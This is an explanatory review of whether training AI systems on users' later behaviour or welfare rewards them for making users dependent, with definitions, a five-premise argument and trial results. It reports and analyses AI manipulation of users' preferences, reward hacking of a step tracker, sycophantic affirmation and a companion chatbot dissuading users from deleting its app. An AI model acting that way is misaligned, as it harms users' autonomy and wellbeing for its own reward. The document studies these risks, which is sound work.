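# Whether reinforcement learning on long-term user outcomes teaches AI systems to make their users dependent

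## Training an AI system on what its users do later

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. In chess or Go, the reward comes from the rules of the game. In an app that recommends videos or a chatbot that gives advice, it usually depends on what users do, such as whether they click or come back the next week. Some researchers now propose to reward systems for changes in users' health or exam results.

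A developer who rewards a system for what its users do or feel later presumably wants it to serve them well, but the system can also raise that reward by changing the users so that they return more often, rate it more kindly or manage less well alone. One such change is an increase in dependence, the gap between how well a person does with the system and how well they would do if it disappeared. Whether training on later outcomes would teach a system to widen that gap depends on both the learning algorithm and the users.

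### An assistant that sees the same user every week

Suppose a café owner uses an AI assistant on Sunday evenings to get her accounts in order. In reinforcement learning, the state is the information the assistant has, such as this week's receipts, her earlier questions and how far she got last time. The action is what the assistant does in response, such as reconciling the accounts itself or taking her through the steps so she does it herself. The policy is the rule, learned in training, for choosing an action in each state. The reward comes afterwards, and the developer decides what it measures. It might be 1 for each Sunday she opens the app and 0 for each Sunday she doesn't.

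Nobody writes the policy by hand. Training compares the rewards that followed different actions, over many users and many weeks, and shifts the policy towards the actions that did better. The quantity it tries to raise is a weighted sum of all the rewards to come, which textbooks call the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward after the action and r₂ is the reward a week later. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. At γ = 0, only the first reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten weeks after the first still counts for about a third of its full value, and at γ = 0.4 for about a ten-thousandth. The discount factor therefore largely determines the horizon, which is how far ahead the consequences of an action still matter in training. A developer can also set the horizon with a cut-off, such as ignoring everything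 after sixty days. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) stress that the designer, not the system, chooses the horizon, often with no precedent to go by.

A health trial scheduled to begin in autumn 2026 comes close to this set-up. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, describe a phone app that decides twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to send a person a suggestion to be active. Seventy-five people are due to use it for 36 weeks. The algorithm receives one reward for each week's twelve decisions, a questionnaire score for how the person feels about being physically active. It also takes later weeks' scores into account, weighted by a discount factor. Badly timed suggestions can become a burden and lower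 the score a week or more later, so the designers also give the algorithm a running estimate of how useful each person finds the app.

### Reactions, later behaviour and later welfare

Developers can reward a system for three kinds of user outcome. Immediate reactions are what a user does right away, such as clicking, buying something or giving a thumbs-up. Later behaviour includes return visits, listening time over months and whether the user keeps a subscription. Later welfare is how the user's life goes, including their health, income and what they have learned. For the café owner, these might be a thumbs-up on tonight's reply, a renewed subscription next spring, and a profit at the end of the year or the ability to read her own balance sheet.

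Users' reactions are the easiest to collect, and some developers of language models already train on them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for example, presents a method that learns from what users write in ordinary conversations and from each user's longer history. Later behaviour takes longer to collect, but the company can still find it in its own logs. Welfare mostly has to be measured outside the product, which is one reason why developers who care about it may use return visits as a substitute.

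*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) treats return visits as a sign of satisfaction and gives a formula for rewarding them. Its shopping recommender can earn reward when a customer clicks, keeps scrolling or comes back soon. The reward for coming back is β/v, where v is the time between two visits and β is a constant, so a shorter gap earns a larger reward. The paper's justification is that satisfied people use a system more often. That is plausible for a shop, but the formula gives just as much reward when a customer returns out of habit or because she can no longer do without the system.

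Spotify has used a podcast recommender with a sixty-day horizon, described by Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. It uses "stickiness models" to forecast how strong a habit a listener will form with a particular show. The paper reports that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stay with. In one A/B test, a comparison between randomly assigned groups of users, listening time attributable to recommendations rose by 81 per cent over sixty days for the affected users.

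### Why developers want the later outcomes

That mismatch is the main commercial reason for considering what users do after they click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem at Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images. The ideal reward would be a discounted sum that credits each recommendation after which the user returns within a set period. But returns are too rare and come too late for that to work, and nobody can tell which image brought a person back.

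The team looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts return. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the two previous weeks, they compared the roughly 4 per cent who then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks with the rest. Saving images and following one image deep into related ones predicted this increase. Skimming across many topics also seemed to predict it, but no longer did once the team controlled for how much each person had seen. The resulting model predicted only moderately well, and the team acknowledges that some of the evidence is observational.

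From this they built proxy rewards: a bonus for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the visit, a bonus for engagement with a topic new to the user, and a penalty for images that a user opens and closes almost immediately. The penalty first used a one-second threshold for all users. Overall figures for the home feed improved, and the team found only after measuring for longer that retention was getting worse among less regular users. They halved the threshold for that group and retuned the weights, and the trends then became positive for both groups. The gains are small (one version of the bonus for deeper visits raised weekly active users by 0.1 per cent), but Pinterest has deployed the framework on its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

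This is not strictly reinforcement learning, because ordinary prediction models estimate the proxies and the ranking formula adds them up. But it has the same target, which is users' later behaviour. The paper uses the phrase "long-term user value", but its tests measure only what people do on the site.

Other researchers want to reward welfare itself. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that today's language models learn too much from human prejudgement, in which an expert rates a piece of advice before anyone has acted on it. If the expert fails to see the advice's merit, it gets no reward, so the system cannot become much better than its raters. Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards instead, which measure what happened afterwards. A health assistant could earn reward from resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results,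 and other assistants from a user's own report of pain or fatigue. Such an agent would follow a person for months or years and could accept a step that does no good now, or even some harm, for a later gain. Their list of possible signals includes exam results and income alongside visits, likes and profit, so it does not separate users' later welfare from their later behaviour.

Some of the demand for training on later outcomes comes from people who already worry about dependence and hope such training will fix the problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes current assistants as short-term collaborators and recommends that developers optimise for people's long-term capability and autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests training on long-term user outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction.

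### The person who supplies the reward

Reinforcement learning separates a system from its environment, which is everything the system cannot change at will, though its actions may affect it. A chess program's environment includes the board and the opponent, but its moves cannot change what counts as checkmate. The café owner is also part of the assistant's environment, but her behavior determines the reward. Whether she opens the app on Sunday depends on her mood, her habits, her actual abilities and her opinion of them, and the assistant's replies can alter all of these. The assistant therefore cannot set its own reward directly, but it can influence the person who produces it.

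Silver and Sutton accept that rewards may come from humans in the agent's environment, and they expect a user's report of how a cake tasted to lead to better recipes than an expert's judgement of the recipe beforehand. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that if users' preferences change, and later rewards depend on those preferences, training can exploit the way they change. In their example, Alice wants an assistant to help her eat healthily, and its developer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health brings more satisfaction than steadily encouraging her to eat better. Alice ends up truly content with her unhealthy meals, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

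An AI system can manipulate a measurement of its user's welfare, though less easily than it can talk the user into feeling satisfied. In a reply to Silver and Sutton, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) imagines an agent rewarded for the steps counted by a wearable tracker. The agent could take the tracker from its owner and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the owner to exercise without end. Silver and Sutton address cases of this sort by letting users' feedback correct a bad reward as the agent goes along, though they concede that this guarantees nothing. This approach is weakest where the agent's actions have also shaped the feedback, as they have with Alice.

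It isn't wrong in itself for a system to change people. A tutor fails if her pupils learn nothing, and the trial that Liu and colleagues plan is meant to change people's attitudes to exercise. The reward should therefore be judged by which changes it encourages.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose the reward in the café owner's case is 1 for each Sunday she opens the app, and γ = 0.9. If the assistant always does the accounts for her and she comes back every week indefinitely, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it teaches her, and after five Sundays she does the accounts herself and cancels, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. Both policies get the same reward on the first Sunday, so the difference comes entirely from the later visits lost by teaching her. Training on this reward would favour doing the accounts for her.

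The numbers are invented, and they assume much of what needs showing. An owner who has learned something might trust the assistant more and bring it harder questions. To get from the toy case to a claim about real systems, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system can make people dependent. Some of the actions open to it widen the gap between how users do with it and how they would do without it.
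2. Dependent users bring more reward. They return more, pay longer, rate more kindly or score better on whatever the developer measures, compared with users whom the system has served in other ways.
3. The horizon is long enough to collect the gain. Dependence may take weeks to build, and training has to count the rewards that come after that.
4. Training finds the strategy. The algorithm has to try the relevant actions and pick out their delayed effect from everything else that happens in a user's life.
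5. Nothing in the reward or the training counters it. No other term in the reward, and no other part of the training process, makes the strategy a losing one.

If all five premises hold, training will tend to produce a system that makes its users dependent. If any one fails, training will not produce dependence in this way, but dependence may still arise in others. For example, a company could deliberately build a product that makes its users dependent. The fourth premise probably should not be taken for granted. Maystre and colleagues compare estimating one recommendation's effect on months of listening to estimating a single unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health.

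Training makes actions more frequent when higher returns followed them. This can produce this result even if the assistant has no goal of keeping the café owner, no representation of her as someone who might leave, and no concept of dependence. The developer need not intend the result either, and might have trouble noticing it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that an assistant optimised for engagement can, over long use, shift a user's preferences towards ones it can satisfy more easily, and that no single exchange would clearly reveal this, because each reply can look helpful on its own.

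The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Studies of people are relevant to the first two. The third depends on how developers set up training, the fourth on what learning algorithms do in practice, and testing the fifth requires examining particular reward designs. The following sections first define what counts as cultivating dependence, because a café owner who happily hands her accounts to an AI system may simply be delegating work that it does well. They then discuss the premises in order.

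## What it means to cultivate dependence

As a formula, the café owner's dependence on her assistant is:

dependence = W − U

Here W is her performance with the assistant, and U is her unaided performance. The measure has to suit the case, and might be the accuracy of her accounts, her mark in an exam or how well she copes with a bad week.

The difference grows if W rises because the assistant has become more useful. It also grows if U falls because she has lost skill, confidence or the friends she used to ask. To separate the two, let N be how well she would be doing today if she had never had the assistant. Then

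W − U = (W − N) + (N − U)

where W − N is the help she gets, and N − U is what using the assistant has cost her in ability to manage alone. Suppose her accounts would be 60 per cent accurate had she never used it and are 95 per cent accurate with it. If her own skill is intact, U is also 60, and her dependence of 35 points consists entirely of help. If her skill has slipped to 40, her dependence is 55 points, of which 20 are loss. If the assistant has taught her and she now manages 85 alone, her dependence is only 10.

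Only the loss is plainly bad for her. A rise in W takes nothing away from her, although it leaves her with more to lose if the company closes. She can also suffer the loss without forgetting anything. If she had kept doing her own accounts, she might have reached 75 by now, and an unchanged 60 would then be a loss of 15 points.

Other measures leave out how well the person performs alone. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2026 metric framework, defines a dependency ratio as the AI system's performance divided by the joint performance of person and system. If the assistant alone would score 90 and the pair would score 95, the ratio is about 0.95, whether the person is an expert bookkeeper or has no bookkeeping experience.

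### Use, trust, attachment and addiction

Frequent use is a poor guide to dependence. Somebody who checks a weather app ten times a day would lose little without it. The reliance scale in *Who's in Charge?* runs from people who function normally without AI to people who cannot get through the day without it, and does not count hours of use. People use the word "dependence" more loosely in everyday speech. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) named habitual use, efficiency and delegation as contributors to dependence, and saw loss of ability as central to it. One reported being unable to start projects without brainstorming with AI, a habit that does affect unaided performance.

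Handing over work also differs from losing the ability to do it. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimate how many steps an average user would need for a task without the AI tool (m), count the steps a person took with it (n), and compute (m − n)/m. If closing the month's books would take ten steps without the tool and an owner does it in four, the score is 0.6. In their study of 40 freelance developers, the average score was 0.451 for those given one hour for a coding task and 0.308 for those given four. Higher scores generally went with poorer understanding of the finished code. Yet one cluster of developers offloaded a good deal and still understood their code well, and their comments suggest they were using the tool to learn about unfamiliar tasks.

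Dependence is a fact about outcomes rather than an attitude like trust, so a tenant can depend on a landlord she distrusts. Philosophers often treat reliance as an attitude too. Alonso (2020) argues in *What is reliance?* that it guides thought and action more tightly than ordinary belief does. A person might drop such an attitude overnight but would take longer to regain a lost skill.

Research on decision-making uses "over-reliance" in a narrower sense than dependence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the traditional view, that people over-rely when they follow incorrect advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives another possible criterion, that people over-rely when they accept a system's suggestions more often than the system is right. Both definitions concern mistakes people make while using the system. A business owner whose assistant is never wrong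 cannot over-rely on it in either sense, but she can still forget how to read a balance sheet.

Attachment and addiction should also be distinguished from lost skill. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) treats deskilling and addiction as distinct risks, linking deskilling to the atrophy of critical thinking and addiction to attachment. Someone may be fond of a chatbot and still manage well without it. A compulsive user may do worse with it than they would a year after giving it up, so that W − U is negative over the year even if the first week without it is miserable.

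Finally, leaving a provider can be hard even for someone who has lost no ability. An expert bookkeeper with five years of receipts in one company's app will hesitate to switch to another. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, calls a relationship with an assistant materially dependent when it is materially costly to exit. Conversely, a business owner who can switch to a rival provider in an afternoon may be unable to do her accounts without some AI system.

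### Practical, emotional and epistemic dependence

The café owner's dependence is practical, since it concerns a task. Emotional dependence concerns how a person copes with loneliness, stress or grief. Manzini and colleagues place attachment on a spectrum from the harmless, like a child's attachment to a toy, to cases where parting with the technology is emotionally difficult or impossible, and they use "emotional dependence" only for those cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In the formula, a person who lets friendships lapse has lower U, because fewer people can help when the chatbot is unavailable.

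Epistemic dependence means relying on the system's judgement of what is true or right. *Who's in Charge?* has a separate scale for people who place an AI system's judgement above their own, and it counts "you know better than me" as a moderate case. Deferring to an expert is often sensible, as the paper notes about deferring to doctors. But epistemic dependence can hide the other kinds. Someone who asks the assistant whether she is using it too much is relying on it for the judgement she would need to notice a problem, and any ratings she gives the developer will partly reflect the assistant's own opinion.

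### The causal condition

A system cultivates dependence when it makes users dependent because doing so raised its reward in training. Two assistants could give the café owner identical replies even though only one of them is cultivating dependence. Suppose training rewarded the first only for tonight's thumbs-up. It does her accounts because tired people like finished accounts, and her failure to learn is a side effect that added nothing to its reward. Suppose training rewarded the second for her later visits, as in the earlier calculation, so that teaching her would have lowered its reward. Her failure to learn is then part of why training reinforced those replies. In principle, a researcher could test for this by retraining both assistants with rewards that no longer depend on whether users can manage alone. The first would behave as before, while the second might start to teach.

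*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has an intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A system may not learn a behaviour it has an incentive for, for example because training was too short or the data too limited. Cultivated dependence therefore requires that the system learned the behaviour because of the incentive, but it does not require intent. Carroll and colleagues also point out that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating human writing. A chatbot that had learned possessiveness from romantic novels could make people dependent without any reward for doing so, and that dependence too would be a side effect.

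Companies can also make users dependent on purpose. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, report that Replika, a companion chatbot, has dissuaded users from deleting the app. They observe that training can produce such behaviour as a by-product, but that it is also what one would expect from a company seeking to exploit its users. The behaviour alone does not show whether the company intended it, yet both responsibility and the remedy depend on that. A company can delete an instruction it wrote, whereas a learned tendency may return the next time the company trains on the same reward.

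OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment addresses dependence that a developer creates deliberately. A developer could keep it in good faith and still cultivate dependence if its measure of users' benefit rose when they became less able to cope alone.

### Five test cases

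Glasses create a large gap between aided and unaided performance (W − U). Nearly all of that gap is help, because wearing glasses does not generally weaken the eyes. No training process shaped them to keep their wearers short-sighted. A definition based only on a large W − U would wrongly count glasses as cultivating dependence, so the definition needs both the loss term and the causal condition.

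Satellite navigation is a less clear case, because drivers who follow it may never learn their way around. *Who's in Charge?* argues that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS is not disempowered. On its account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. That seems right about the stars, although the loss term is still above zero. An ordinary navigation app that only looks for the fastest route doesn't cultivate this loss. It would if training had rewarded the app each time a driver opened it, and the app had come to hide the wider map because drivers who learned the roads stopped opening it.

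A patient with a new knee may depend heavily on her physiotherapist for a month. If the treatment works, she can do more unaided and the physiotherapist discharges her. We therefore learn little from high dependence at one moment, and need to judge a policy over the whole course of treatment. A physiotherapist who charges by the session has an incentive to keep her patients, but she discharges them anyway, which shows that professional norms or a concern for reputation can outweigh an incentive.

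It is hard to judge whether a psychotherapist who never discharges anyone is making his patients dependent. One patient may have a lasting condition and would get worse without him. Another could have stopped after twenty sessions but has learned to doubt every decision she makes alone. Both come weekly for ten years, so you can't tell them apart from attendance records. The therapist may not have intended the second patient's self-doubt. He may have drifted over the years towards whatever led people to book again, and training can change an AI system's policy in much the same way.

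A tutor who supplies answers raises a pupil's homework marks, but the pupil misses the learning and gets no better at the subject. Whether supplying answers is wrong depends on what the person came for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that is different if they have said they want to improve. A pupil has usually come to learn, even if she only wants to finish tonight's homework. Under the causal condition, a tutor trained on homework marks produces dependence as a side effect, while one trained on subscription renewals may cultivate it.

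### Withdrawn when, and compared with what?

Under this definition, dependence is a matter of how well someone would do without the system, which varies with when the system disappears. The café owner would be in trouble if she lost her assistant the night before a tax deadline, but with three months' notice she could take a course. Emotional dependence also changes with time. Kirk and colleagues cite companion users who felt distress during routine maintenance and grief when services closed, but how someone feels on the first evening does not show how they will be doing a year later.

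The answer also depends on what other help remains. Without the assistant, the owner could use a rival product, hire an accountant or ask her sister. A fair comparison also has to count the alternatives that people gave up. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired man who doesn't register for a healthcare programme that would help him get around, because his assistant already does. If the assistant is later discontinued, he may have lost no skill, but he is worse off than if he had never used it, because he would already be on the programme.

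N is the hardest quantity to establish, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a history of using the system. Padmakumar and colleagues compare each user with an average one, which makes their score easy to reuse, but researchers can learn little from it about what a particular user could once do. Carroll and colleagues consider using a person's starting point as the baseline but find it inadequate, because people change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them. The inaction baseline, which is how the user would have developed if the system had done nothing, handles this problem better. Researchers can estimate it for a group by withholding the system from some people at random, though this gets harder once workplaces expect everyone to use AI.

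Even a perfect inaction baseline leaves out what a user could have learned from a different assistant. If the café owner would never have learned bookkeeping by herself, an assistant that avoids teaching her has not made her worse off by that standard. But she scores 25 points below the 85 she would have reached with an assistant that taught her. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first shows whether the system made her worse at managing alone, and the second shows what she missed because training favoured one policy over another. Any claim that a system increased dependence should therefore specify the baseline, the time after withdrawal and the other help available.

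### Choosing to depend

People may reasonably choose to depend on AI. The café owner could decide that she would rather have her evenings free than do her own bookkeeping, as people who hire accountants do. One participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* described pressure to work faster and said that spending hours on a problem without help yielded little. *Who's in Charge?* also accepts that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they cede authority.

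Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, rejects this defence for the extreme case. He imagines an AI system that acts in humanity's best interests and decides so much better than people do that deciding for themselves becomes irrational. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot look after their own interests, and holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. That is a strong premise, and it fits a person who no longer decides how to live much better than one who no longer reconciles receipts. Still, it shows why a good outcome may not be enough to justify dependence.

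An AI system may have shaped its user's choices. Kirk and colleagues propose "socioaffective alignment", aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other over time. A user's goals change over a long relationship, though most alignment work treats them as fixed before the conversation starts. Kirk and colleagues identify three resulting dilemmas: whether to serve a person's present wishes or her later growth, how she can still make her own choices while the system influences them, and how to weigh the system's company against other people's. These correspond roughly to practical, epistemic and emotional dependence.

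They also describe "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of her long-term well-being. Cultivated dependence overlaps with this but need not involve short-term rewards. A system rewarded for a user's visits a year from now is also optimizing for a long-term outcome, but that outcome is her continued use of the system rather than her well-being.

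Manzini and colleagues base their account on what makes relationships between people appropriate, and identify four values: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They separate benefit from flourishing because a relationship can please someone every day and still leave her no room to grow. Autonomy requires informed and voluntary consent. Ticking a box at sign-up can hardly provide that, because people can't foresee how they will use a general assistant. Care requires developers, among other things, to limit the harm if they withdraw a service that people have come to need. Manzini and colleagues also recommend that developers test for emotional dependence even if they didn't design for it, and point to the norms of therapists, which combine friendliness with emotional distance.

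It is hard to say when a person's endorsement should count. Before she starts, the café owner cannot know what relying on the assistant will be like. Two years later, she may approve because relying on it has changed what she wants, as with Alice and her unhealthy meals. It would help to ask her at both times and to make sure she can still choose otherwise. If training has steered the assistant away from teaching because owners who learn tend to cancel, the fact that she is happy with finished accounts does not show that she would have turned down lessons.

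## Whether an AI system can make people dependent

Researchers can test the first premise, that an AI system can make people dependent, by giving the system to a randomly chosen group and later taking it away. People who never had it provide an estimate of N, and people who have just lost it provide U. Both are easy to measure for a skill such as arithmetic. Most trials on loneliness and attachment rely on questionnaires and don't follow people after they lose the chatbot, so they measure what people feel or want more than how they cope alone.

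### Unaided work after AI help

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with roughly 1,000 high-school pupils practising mathematics. Some had unrestricted use of GPT-4, some had a scaffolded tutor that supported their own work instead of simply supplying solutions, and a control group had no AI. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. The scaffolded tutor prevented part of the harm.

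The pupils may have learned less than the control group because GPT-4 did some of the practice work for them. That counts as a loss in the sense defined earlier, even if they didn't forget any mathematics.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults, each lasting about a quarter of an hour. In the first, people worked through fifteen fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve, with the solutions already loaded, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, which the researchers treated as giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with a preliminary test, and the third used reading comprehension. The results on the last three problems were:

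| Task | People analysed | Solved: never had AI | Solved: after losing AI | Skipped: never had AI | Skipped: after losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The gaps in problems solved, 17, 6 and 13 percentage points, are estimates of N − U. The first is probably too high. The first experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. As a result, the analysis left out 43 of the 163 people in the control group, compared with 6 of the 191 who had the AI. The second experiment screened people before they saw the AI, and the gap fell to 6 points. The difference in skipping in that experiment was also small enough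 to be due to chance.

Pay did not depend on correct answers in the fraction experiments, so some people may have skipped problems because effort no longer seemed worthwhile after a run of instant answers. This is close to the paper's main explanation, that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. Such a loss of motivation would be less serious than forgetting how to add fractions, and it might disappear if people had something at stake in the result.

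The way people used the assistant may matter too. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the groups probably differed in ways that the preliminary test did not detect. Those who reported not using the AI at all solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the control group, which had no AI either.

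All three experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI. The paper also cites a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), which found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. The paper lists Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies among largely correlational work.

AI help does not always leave people measurably worse off. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people who played a board game with an AI assistant finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for 100 people who played without one. The first group had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the AI, so they seem to have learned little from its help. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of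 −0.31). They may have followed its advice without thinking, or weaker players may have relied on it more.

### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

The evidence on emotional dependence is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

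The assigned conditions had small effects, and not always the expected ones. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less emotionally dependent than people who typed, with regression coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who could choose any topic. People talked to the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and typed for 4.4, so the voice itself probably increased use. This weakens the voice comparison, because holding time constant leaves out any effect the voice had on dependence by keeping people talking.

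People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even allowing for their scores at the start. But nobody assigned them to talk for longer, and someone having a bad month may both talk more to a chatbot and see less of her friends. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few people seem to have become strongly attached.

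*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found a clearer effect of topic. Among people assigned personal topics, the share who would choose to talk to AI about personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. (People answered the two questions separately, so they could choose both.) Neither share changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. The personal conversations therefore changed whom people wanted to confide in, even though those people had scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than people with a free choice of topic. A questionnaire about needing a chatbot can miss a gradual change in where someone turns for support.

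Even one conversation can have this effect, at least briefly. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted. These are stated preferences, though, and the human partners were strangers, who are weak substitutes for friends.

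### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a model's behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim to have lived experiences and show an interest in the user as a friend might, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of the vector. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

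On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to a relationship-seeking model felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended than people who talked to a distant one. They also felt 10.3 points better understood, were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the model and acting on its advice. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the model's manner made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later.

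After the first conversation, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same weeks. Kirk and colleagues connect this to research on addiction, where a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. They classified 23 per cent of participants as following this pattern. Random variation would probably put some people in this group, so the comparison between models is more informative. Relationship-seeking models produced about one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

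The trial's one behavioural measure gives weaker support. At the end, people could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their model, and 44 per cent did. But on average they were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to distant ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the most distant version. Although people became more attached, the warmer models had no detectable effect on their emotional health or social lives.

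Affirming people's views, a different kind of warmth, had a similar effect in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one or one that challenged them, while a fourth group had no AI. People normally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming AI than with the neutral one. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. People with the affirming AI were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one.

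People who used the affirming AI didn't spend less time with other people. They still felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for those who used the neutral AI. The size of this gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in social satisfaction. If the effect lasts, people could keep all their friends but get less satisfaction from them.

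### Companion users over longer periods

The trials lasted a month at most, and people took part because researchers asked them to. Regular users of companion chatbots may stay for years, but because they chose to use them, cause and effect are hard to separate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. The study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026).

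About 12 per cent of users said companionship was their main reason for using the service. They had lower well-being than other users, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a great deal. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to come for companionship. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so the purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, similarly found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to well-being than how much they used it.

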